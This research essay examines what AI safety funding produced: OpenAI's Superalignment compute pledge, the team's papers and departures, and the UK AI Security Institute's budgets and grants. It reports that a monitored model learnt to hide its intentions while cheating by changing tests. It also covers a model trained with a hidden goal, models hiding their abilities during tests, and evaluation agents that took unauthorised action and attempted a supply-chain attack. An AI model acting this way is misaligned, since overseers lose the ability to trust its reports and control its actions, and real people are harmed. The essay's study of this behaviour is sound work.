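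Applying the 25 points to AI assumes that losing FTX hurt both fields equally. It may have hurt biosecurity more, because AI researchers without grants could apply to technology companies, or less, because biologists could apply to large government health agencies. Interest in pandemics was probably fading by 2023, but this would matter only if it affected FTX's grantees and other biosecurity groups differently. ChatGPT also affected biosecurity by raising concern that AI could help people make biological weapons.

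The outcome has to mean the same thing in both fields. Whether each grantee still worked on the same problem two years later is a better measure than papers, because laboratory biology experiments take longer to publish than machine learning results. The archived grant list and public career histories could be used to check what each grantee was working on.

It is unclear whether anyone has made either comparison. McAleese's lists do not record who funded each organisation. The public data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* are more useful, because they link papers to the funders named in their acknowledgements. But someone who left the field when they lost their grant would have no later papers in the data.

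## How much compute did OpenAI's Superalignment team get, and what followed its end?

Some questions in AI safety can only be studied on large models, and in 2023 few organisations outside the big AI companies could afford to train or modify one. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute therefore looked like a bigger gain for the field than most grants.

The research plan depended on that compute. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set the goal of building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at the work as a person, and running it on a vast scale. The team planned to use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, search models for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity, and train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

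According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Superalignment co-leader Jan Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new team. So some of what Superalignment later published would probably have appeared without the pledge.

### What the pledge meant

OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. "To date" seems to limit the promise to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Some early readers took it to mean a fifth of everything the company would have until 2027, which would have been more because its compute was growing fast.

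Let S be the amount of computing that the capacity secured by July 2023 could do in one year. Suppose that OpenAI's total then doubled every year, to 2S, 4S and 8S. The pledge could mean any of the following:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything, as it grows | 0.2S | 0.4S | 0.8S | 1.6S | 3S | 20% |
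| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 0.2S | 0.2S | 0.2S | 0.2S | 0.8S | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's worth, spread evenly | 0.05S | 0.05S | 0.05S | 0.05S | 0.2S | 1.3% |
| A fifth of one year's worth, mostly at the end | 0.01S | 0.01S | 0.01S | 0.17S | 0.2S | 1.3% |
| The company's total | S | 2S | 4S | 8S | 15S | 100% |

The doubling is an assumption, probably a cautious one. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. If that pace held for all four years, the total would be 40S. Using 0.2S every year would then be 2% of that total, and using 0.05S every year would be 0.5%.

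The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because a company can secure chips by contract long before it receives them. If only 40 of every 100 secured units were running in July 2023, a fifth of the secured total would have been 20 units, or half of the compute OpenAI could use at the time. A company with a popular product would not give one team that much at once, so OpenAI may have intended to give the team most of its share later.

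It is also unclear who was meant to receive the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to the problem and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling up methods for use in products. Work by other teams could therefore count toward the four-year pledge, which runs until mid-2027. OpenAI seems never to have published how much compute it has used for this purpose.

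### What arrived

The first evidence came within days of the team's end, in Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had to rely on the company's ordinary allocation, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between those reviews, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

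One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

In a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received only 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. The company disputes that reason, but its recorded reply does not give a different figure.

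The two investigations may not be fully independent. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous and the New Yorker passage didn't name its four, so some people may have spoken to both. The investigations also measured the team's share of compute against different totals. If the company's compute had doubled by the time the team ended, 1 to 2% of the new total would equal 2 to 4% of the amount secured in July 2023. That is still far below 20%, and all the sources agree that the team fell well short of that share.

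Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the promise is read. A share of 1 to 2% is well short of the first three readings in the table. It would be compatible with the last one, in which nearly all the compute comes in the fourth year, but OpenAI dissolved the team in its first year. The strongest evidence against this generous reading is a New Yorker report that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

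Even 1 to 2% was a lot of compute by the standards of AI safety. The New Yorker valued the pledged 20% at potentially more than a billion dollars. If a billion dollars bought that share for four years, each percentage point was worth about $1 million a month, and the team received $10 million to $21 million of compute in ten months. Divided among 25 people, that is $400,000 to $830,000 each, more than the roughly $300,000 a safety researcher might cost for a year. These figures are very rough, and old chips are worth less, but the team probably wasn't short of compute compared with researchers elsewhere, even though it received less than it had been promised.

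### Did the shortage begin with the board crisis?

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, sat on the board and voted for the dismissal. Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after this. They also said Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, which left the team without the only person influential enough to win arguments about compute. Another source disagreed, saying the shortage had been there from the beginning. When Leike resigned, he wrote of having "been sailing against the wind" over the past few months, which suggests that conditions got worse but doesn't show when they started to.

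Both accounts could be true if the team was always short of compute and then got even less. The difference still matters for finding the cause. If the allocation fell sharply after November, the board crisis was itself a shock, and researchers could compare the team's work before and after it. If the allocation had always been 1 to 2%, the problem was how the company set its priorities. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would show which happened, but they are not public.

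Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, might have produced such records. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, the jury found that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The court therefore did not need to decide whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises.

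Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined the board in August 2024, after the Superalignment team was disbanded, said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit above safety. Neither statement helps much in working out the team's share of compute.

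### What an unkept promise can test

OpenAI never gave alignment research a fifth of its compute, although the Superalignment case is often told as if it had and the attempt had failed. We can learn something from the case about promises of compute, but not what that much compute would have achieved.

Estimating the effect of compute means dividing the change in output by the change in compute that the researchers actually received. The earlier alignment team also had some compute, though its share is unknown. If it had 1% and the Superalignment team had 1.5%, the increase was half a percentage point. Using the announced 20% instead would give an increase of 19 points and underestimate the effect of each point by a factor of 38. If the earlier team had 2%, the share fell to 1.5%, and any increase in output had some other cause.

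The promise itself affected hiring and research direction at little cost to OpenAI. Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". It also helped OpenAI advertise to machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, and it gave an existing team a new goal. But a broken promise may do harm that a smaller, honest one would not, because researchers plan projects around the compute they expect. Leike cited the struggle for compute as part of his reason for resigning.

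Comparing the promised and delivered amounts of compute cannot show what the team would have done with the rest. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. That is plausible, but people who didn't get what they asked for may overrate the projects they never ran. The papers give a better idea of where more compute would have helped.

### What the team published

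Most of the research that OpenAI published from the team is in four papers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had a weak present-day model supervise a stronger one. This was a stand-in for a future problem, when people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

They first trained the weak model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making mistakes, and they trained the strong model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers to see the best it could do. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

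gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

In an invented example, the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the best possible score is 75%. The gap recovered is (72 − 60) / (75 − 60) = 80%. A result of zero would mean that the strong model had only copied the weak model, including its mistakes.

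GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Adding a training term that let GPT-4 give confident answers that differed from its supervisor's raised this to nearly 80%. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This is the most worrying result because that task is the closest to how companies train their products.

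Two differences limit the comparison with human supervisors. Small models make different kinds of mistakes from people, and a very capable model might imitate human mistakes more easily. GPT-4 had also been trained on a lot of human text about the tasks it was tested on. No such text would exist for superhuman tasks, so the experiment may have made the problem look easier than it is.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make GPT-4's internal activity readable, which is difficult because single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent this activity using only a few features from a very long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. They trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens (short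 pieces of text).

Compute limited this project. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, so the 16 million features missed a lot. OpenAI suggested that fully mapping a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. A larger compute allocation would have allowed a larger autoencoder, but nobody had shown that finding more features would make a model safer.

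The other two papers were about helping people check a model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese (not the Stephen McAleese who counted the field), Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer code. They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so the researchers knew where those errors were. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, reviewers preferred the model's criticism to that of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs.

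In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that training a strong model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. To address this, they trained a small "verifier" model to judge solutions, and trained the strong model to write sometimes correct solutions that the verifier would accept and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the solutions written to be correct. The strong model was somewhat less accurate than one trained only for correct answers.

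These projects adapted existing models or trained smaller ones alongside them, and none required training a new frontier model from scratch. One would expect this from a team with a small share of the compute, but the team may have chosen the projects for other reasons. The weak-to-strong experiments, for example, required models of many sizes more than one very large training run.

Comparing the number of papers published before and after the team ended in May 2024 would be misleading. Only the weak-to-strong paper came out during the team's ten months, while the other three appeared in June and July 2024. The researchers must have done most of the work on those three earlier, and Leike co-wrote all four. The effects of the team's end could appear only in projects that would have come out in late 2024 or later.

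It is also uncertain how much of this work would have happened without the pledge. In 2022, the earlier alignment team published a study of models that criticise their own answers, and in May 2023 it used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. The critic and interpretability projects continued this work. Weak-to-strong generalisation was the clearest change of direction, and it came five months after the Superalignment team started.

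### The Fast Grants

On the day it published the weak-to-strong paper, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. University laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs.

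According to Leike, OpenAI funded 50 of about 2,700 applications, for a total of $9.9 million. The acceptance rate was under 2%, lower than the 4% in the FTX Future Fund's open call. The median grant was $150,000. University laboratories received about $5.7 million and graduate students about $3.6 million.

Around half the grants covered weak-to-strong generalisation, a term hardly used before December 2023. Others went to interpretability, scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge) and robustness. OpenAI published a new problem, released code for working on it and offered money to people early in their careers, all on the same day. The grants may therefore have influenced the direction of research more than the programme's size suggests.

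The papers that followed are hard to attribute to the grants. Theoretical and experimental work on weak-to-strong generalisation appeared quickly in 2024, but much of it came too soon for the grants to have paid for it, and the original paper would have attracted researchers anyway. Nobody seems to have published a list of what the 50 recipients produced, though acknowledgements in papers would supply part of one. Comparing the recipients with applicants who narrowly missed a grant would be much better. With 2,700 applications, there should be many good applicants who just missed, and OpenAI could identify them if it kept its reviewers' scores.

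Unlike the compute, this money went to people outside OpenAI. It did not depend on the team's quarterly budget, and a student with a one-year fellowship could continue after the team ended. But no part of OpenAI was clearly responsible for offering a second round.

### Where the people went

Sutskever and Leike announced in the same week of May 2024 that they were leaving. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people by Kahn's account, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other positions in the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research but moved to Anthropic that August.

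Leike also joined Anthropic, less than two weeks after resigning, and said that the purpose was to "continue the superalignment mission". Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, on 19 June, as Fortune (2024) reported. The 12 authors of the weak-to-strong paper give an idea of what happened to the rest:

| Destination | Authors of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jan Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Pavel Izmailov |
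| Own company | Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence), Leopold Aschenbrenner (an investment firm) |
| Published further safety research at OpenAI | Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Manas Joglekar |
| Not traced here | Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeffrey Wu |

OpenAI had dismissed Izmailov and Aschenbrenner in April 2024, before the team ended, so the team's end did not cause their moves. Researchers who wrote one prominent paper may also have had better offers than their colleagues.

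Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team, estimated in August 2024 how many people there worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks. He thought the number had fallen from about 30 to 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and it includes people outside the Superalignment team. It suggests that close to half had left within a few months, even though the company had offered them other work.

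The leaders left first at OpenAI, whereas in American biomedicine junior staff did. Their younger colleagues also had skills that rival companies wanted. Many of those who left continued in the same line of work, so the field lost fewer of the team's people than OpenAI did.

Leike cited both compute and a deeper disagreement with the company's leaders about priorities as reasons for leaving. Sutskever gave a different explanation in an October 2025 deposition for the Musk case. According to CTech, he said he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. He had also fallen out with Altman, so more compute for Superalignment might not have kept him.

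Where the departing researchers went affects whether others can benefit from their research. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work. CTech describes Safe Superintelligence as secretive, although investors had given it more than $3 billion and valued it at $32 billion. In Babina and colleagues' study of federal funding cuts, researchers who moved to private money published less. Something similar probably happened with Sutskever, who was an author of the weak-to-strong and autoencoder papers and went on to run Safe Superintelligence, which releases little.

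### Did the research continue?

Parts of the agenda continued in two companies. At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) worked on the old problem of using a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, they had GPT-4o check whether a more capable model cheated on programming tasks, for example by changing the tests instead of fixing the code. GPT-4o caught 95% of one important kind of cheating when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the stronger model to avoid suspicious-looking thoughts, it learnt to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

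Gao also stayed with interpretability. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most connections between neurons are zero, so that people could trace how they did simple tasks. The aim is the same as in the autoencoder paper, but the method has changed from decoding an existing model to building one that is easier to understand.

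Work on the automated alignment researcher, the centre of the 2023 plan, continues most clearly at Anthropic. In 2026 a group there that included Leike and Kirchner gave the weak-to-strong problem to a team of AI agents. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% after several more days. The task suited them because a program could score each attempt. The agents' best idea gave no statistically significant improvement when the group tried it on a production model, so the agents are not yet the general-purpose researcher OpenAI planned.

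Anthropic also pursued the idea of testing methods on deliberately misaligned models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three of them succeeded. But Anthropic had published work on deliberately deceptive models in January 2024, while Superalignment still existed, so it would be wrong to credit this line of research to the people who came from OpenAI.

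Work on the agenda therefore continued after the team ended, but researchers lost months to new jobs, unfinished projects and new computer systems, and those who moved lost access to OpenAI's models. If the team had stayed intact, both companies might have made faster progress, or they might have duplicated each other's work. The later papers show only that a rival employer and other teams at OpenAI continued the work in the team's place.

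### OpenAI's case for integrating safety work

OpenAI described ending the team as a way to spread its members more widely through the company's research. In response to Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended a more practical approach that put less weight on theories about how to make future models safe. In the statement quoted by Kahn, they called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", and argued that experience with real models should guide future work.

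Having safety researchers work close to a product has some advantages. They see real failures early, and their methods are more likely to be used. For example, in OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment (2024), researchers including Joglekar, who also worked on the weak-to-strong paper, taught reasoning models to consult written safety rules in their reasoning before answering. OpenAI used the method in its o-series models. A separate team might have taken longer to get it into a product, or never managed to.

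The argument against integration is that product teams have deadlines, so their managers choose work that helps the next release and usually postpone questions about much more capable systems. A separate team with its own budget protects such research, provided the company delivers that budget. Integration also makes a compute pledge almost impossible to check, because when safety and product work share training runs, someone has to decide what fraction of each run counts as safety research.

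Several of OpenAI's later safety teams also ended or changed. The AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, closed in late 2024. Campbell testified that members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but did not see one that would allow the same work, and left (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). So offering staff other jobs can keep them employed without continuing their research. The newspaper also dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024, but Kahn reported it in May of that year, within days of the event, so the earlier date is almost certainly right.

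OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam in September 2024 to promote the company's mission among its staff and the public. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its six or seven members to other work. Achiam became chief futurist. This was a smaller loss to technical research than the end of Superalignment, because Mission Alignment's main job was communication.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken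 responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team.

The number of safety staff is not enough to establish whether OpenAI does more or less of this work than in 2023. According to KTVU, Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety there, eight times as many as Superalignment had at the end. But the 200 included people who write rules for models, build guardrails and investigate misuse. OpenAI also had many such people in 2023, and it announced Superalignment as an addition to their work. The number is also weak evidence of how freely safety staff can work. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, and that they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

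In August 2026, OpenAI announced that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its compute costs, the same percentage as in its 2023 pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, also reported that the company had paused some frontier training. An overhead of 20% means 20 extra units of compute for every 100 units of monitored work, so its share of total compute depends on how much work the company monitors. The monitoring covers current models, whereas the pledge was mainly for research into controlling future ones. OpenAI could still argue that part of the overhead counts toward the pledge, which also covered putting new methods into use.

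## What has British public money for AI safety produced?

The British government publishes how much it plans to give its AI Security Institute each year, whereas OpenAI seems never to have published how much compute Superalignment received. The institute began in April 2023 as a £100 million taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. It tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, builds software for such tests and pays outside researchers.

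### Budgets and spending

The original £100 million was only partly safety money. Ministers told the UK Parliament in September 2023 that its purpose was to set up a taskforce to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI". They had just renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to stress its role in evaluating risks. No public figure seems to exist for how much of the £100 million the taskforce had spent by the time it became the institute.

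In April 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the AI Security Institute's parent department, allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, which it called "continued investment" (DSIT, 2025). The institute's website describes the £66 million as funding "per financial year", but the allocation for the following years is lower.

In June 2025 the government's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT (2025) split it into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough "to maintain current operations". Before inflation, this is 9% less than the earlier £66 million. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 money, 16% less than the £66 million.

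All these figures are allocations, which DSIT warned were only a guide and might not match final spending because it could move money between years and programmes. In the overview to its 2025/26 accounts, DSIT (2026) described the institute's work but did not report the institute's spending separately, so the amount it spent is known only approximately.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's total backing at £360 million, without stating which years that covers. The allocations from 2025 to 2030 add up to £306 million. If the £360 million covers 2023 to 2030, the first two years cost £54 million, about half of the original £100 million. That would be plausible for a body that was still hiring, but the newspaper may have counted differently.

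The latest funding is much larger than these adjustments. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million but gave no yearly breakdown. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which should not be counted as funding for the institute.

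### From money to publications

| Year | Allocation | Technical staff | Models tested since launch | Blog posts | Main tools and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million announced, no yearly figure | 1 AI researcher in the department in June | No figure | None listed | Demonstrations at the Bletchley Park summit |
| 2024 | No separate figure | 23 in February, over 30 in May | 16 by November | 23 | Inspect; interim international report on AI safety; tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
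| 2025 | £66 million (2025/26) | Over 100 during 2025/26 | Over 30 by October | 33 | ControlArena; persuasion study in *Science*; Frontier AI Trends Report |
| 2026 | £60 million (2026/27) | Over 100 | No newer total | 41 by 26 October | SandboxEscapeBench; cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5; report on overseeing AI |

Hiring lagged well behind the funding announcement. The department had one AI researcher when the chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, according to the fourth progress report of the AI Safety Institute (2024). By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It passed 100 between two and three years after the original announcement.

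The first major tool, Inspect, came out in April 2024, a year after the announcement, and the first technical results followed in May. The *Science* paper and the Trends Report came out in December 2025, 32 months after the announcement. In American biomedical research, it similarly took two to three years for a change in funding to affect the papers published. The institute could release its first tools sooner because software does not have to go through journal publication.

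The AI Security Institute's own list of blog posts mixes research with news about partnerships and grants. By a rough count, 11 of the posts from 2024 presented a study, a test or a tool, compared with 23 in 2025 and 31 in the first ten months of 2026. Technical staff also roughly tripled between May 2024 and 2026, so published output per person probably changed little.

Ilott and Leung explained in *Our First Year* that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. The official count of models tested is out of date. Ministers put it at over 30 in October 2025, and DSIT repeated that figure in July 2026, although the institute had published tests of several newer models by then.

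### What the tests found

The institute tests models in several ways. It uses automated benchmarks, asking a model hundreds of questions to get a quick measure of what it can do. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. In uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, some novices or students get help from AI with a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether it makes them more successful.

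Inspect is the software that runs many of these tests. It handles prompts, lets a model use tools or hold a long conversation, and can have another model grade the answers. The institute made it free, and other governments and some leading AI companies adopted it within months. It is probably the output that has helped other researchers most directly, because each group no longer has to build its own testing system, though a nonprofit could have written similar software.

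The Trends Report used two years of results to measure how quickly models were changing. Computer Weekly reported that models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier. Safeguards had also improved. The time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak (a method for getting round a model's safety rules on many kinds of request) had risen from minutes to several hours.

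It is hard to say how much the institute contributed to those better safeguards. It reports weaknesses to companies, which then try to fix them. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had found dozens of vulnerabilities in their protections against biological misuse. But companies had their own reasons to fix such problems, and the institute has still found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

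Testing has also caused problems. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The institute then changed the security of its evaluations. These reports are useful research on how agents behave, but they resulted from a failure of the institute's own controls.

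### Recruiting 100 technical staff

Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many AI researchers, so the institute adds a "technical talent allowance". Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* lists a base salary of £35,720 for one of the institute's junior bands, plus an allowance of £29,280 to £39,280, for a total of £65,000 to £75,000. The New York Times reports a maximum of £145,000 for staff below the senior leaders and says that many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

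Even if 100 people all earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the £66 million allocation. The rest has to cover pensions, policy and operations staff, testing and other costs. Goolsbee found that some American research spending went to higher pay for scientists. The institute's pay limit makes this less likely in Britain, but it may also prevent the institute from hiring some people it has the money to pay.

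Recruiting from abroad gives the AI Security Institute a larger pool of candidates. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts also require security vetting, which can depend on having lived in Britain for years.

The government does not seem to have published how many technical staff came from companies, universities and nonprofits. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer, said that the institute drew its technical talent from the best AI laboratories. The careers of a few prominent people give more detail:

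| Person | Role | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Led OpenAI's governance team |
| Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | Chief scientist and research director | Between them, led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, an intelligence agency |
| Xander Davies | Red team leader | Studied at Harvard, then chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco |

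Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 and took a large pay cut, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. Her move gave the government expertise it lacked, but it did not add a person to AI safety because she already worked in the field. Davies is harder to classify because he might otherwise have worked on safety at a company. Most of these people are leaders, whom the institute would naturally choose for their experience, so its junior staff may include many more newcomers.

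The estimate of what the money added depends heavily on how many of the institute's technical staff were new to safety work. By Stephen McAleese's counts, the technical field grew by about 300 people between 2022 and 2025. If all 100 of the institute's technical staff were new, they would equal a third of that growth. If all of them had moved from other safety jobs, the institute would have added nobody directly, although their old employers might have hired replacements.

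Career histories could show who had worked on safety before joining the institute, but not what the others would have done without it. The later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a job there would be better evidence of that. If most of them found safety work elsewhere, the institute mainly changed where people worked.

### Did the new name change the research?

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to MPs ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that "security" better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or free speech, but would keep studying the possibility that people lose control of AI. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse, according to the announcement reprinted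 in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

Much of this was already under way. In its first year the institute tested models for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous action, weak safeguards and effects on society. A rough sorting of its blog posts by main subject shows which topics grew later:

| Main subject | February 2024 to the renaming (25 posts) | Rest of 2025 (31 posts) | January to October 2026 (41 posts) |
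|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, alignment and control | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Cyber abilities and defence | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Fraud, child abuse and other crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Influence on people | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The remaining posts covered other topics, general methods and institutional news. Crime had no post of its own before the change of name, so the new interest in it fits that change. But work on autonomy, alignment and control grew the most, although critics of a narrower security focus might have expected it to shrink. It includes ControlArena, a library for experiments on limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do, and studies of whether models hide their abilities during tests.

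The rise in cyber posts came more than a year after the renaming, so the new name is unlikely to have caused it. By 2026 models had become much better at hacking. In April that year, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of fears about what it could do to computer networks. The institute would probably have studied these hacking abilities under either name.

Money does not explain the change in direction well either. DSIT announced the £66 million seven weeks after the renaming and presented it as a continuation of earlier funding. The institute also had about three times as many technical staff by 2025/26 as in May 2024, so it could add topics without abandoning old ones. Blog posts are an imperfect measure of the institute's direction, because it chooses what to publish and a short announcement counts as much as a two-year study.

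### Grants to outside researchers

The institute has also run three grant programmes, one from before the change of name and two from after it.

| Programme | Applications opened | Total funding | Largest grant | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £8.5 million planned, £4 million in the first phase | £200,000 | 20 in the first phase |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £200,000 | At least 25 if it spends the full amount |
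| Alignment Project | 2025 | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | £1 million | 60 in the first round |

The Systemic Safety Grants paid for research on the wider risks of using AI throughout society. The government announced the money in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, but applications did not open until October and the institute named the winners the following April. Most of the funded research could not start until eleven months after the announcement.

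The Challenge Fund covered safeguards against misuse, human oversight of AI and the protection of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. In its announcement, DSIT (2025) gave priority to ideas "that would not be realised without this support". This was an attempt to avoid substituting public money for other funding, but it is hard to enforce because applicants have an incentive to say that they have no other funder, and officials cannot easily check whether a foundation would have funded the work.

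The Alignment Project is by far the largest of the three, and it began after the institute had dropped "safety" from its name. It supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, but some of the money may be for later rounds. Greenberg reports in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* that the project also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The credits could help university researchers with the shortage of compute that had limited even OpenAI's own team.

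Only part of the £27 million is British public money. The partners at launch included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian institute and two other British public funders. Some of them would probably have supported alignment research anyway. The institute may still have increased total funding for alignment research by finding good projects and persuading partners to pay for them, but estimating the increase would require the partners' earlier budgets.

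It is too early to judge the research itself. The institute announced the first Alignment Project grants in February 2026, so those projects would have had less than ten months by December. The Systemic Safety and Challenge Fund projects have had longer, so they would be a better place to start an evaluation.

### Would the work have happened without the money?

The institute could not exist without public money, but others could have done some of its work, since the nonprofit METR and the AI companies also test advanced models. Government money probably added most where the institute's official status mattered. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. A charity with the same budget might not have received that access or been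 able to work as closely with Britain's intelligence agencies.

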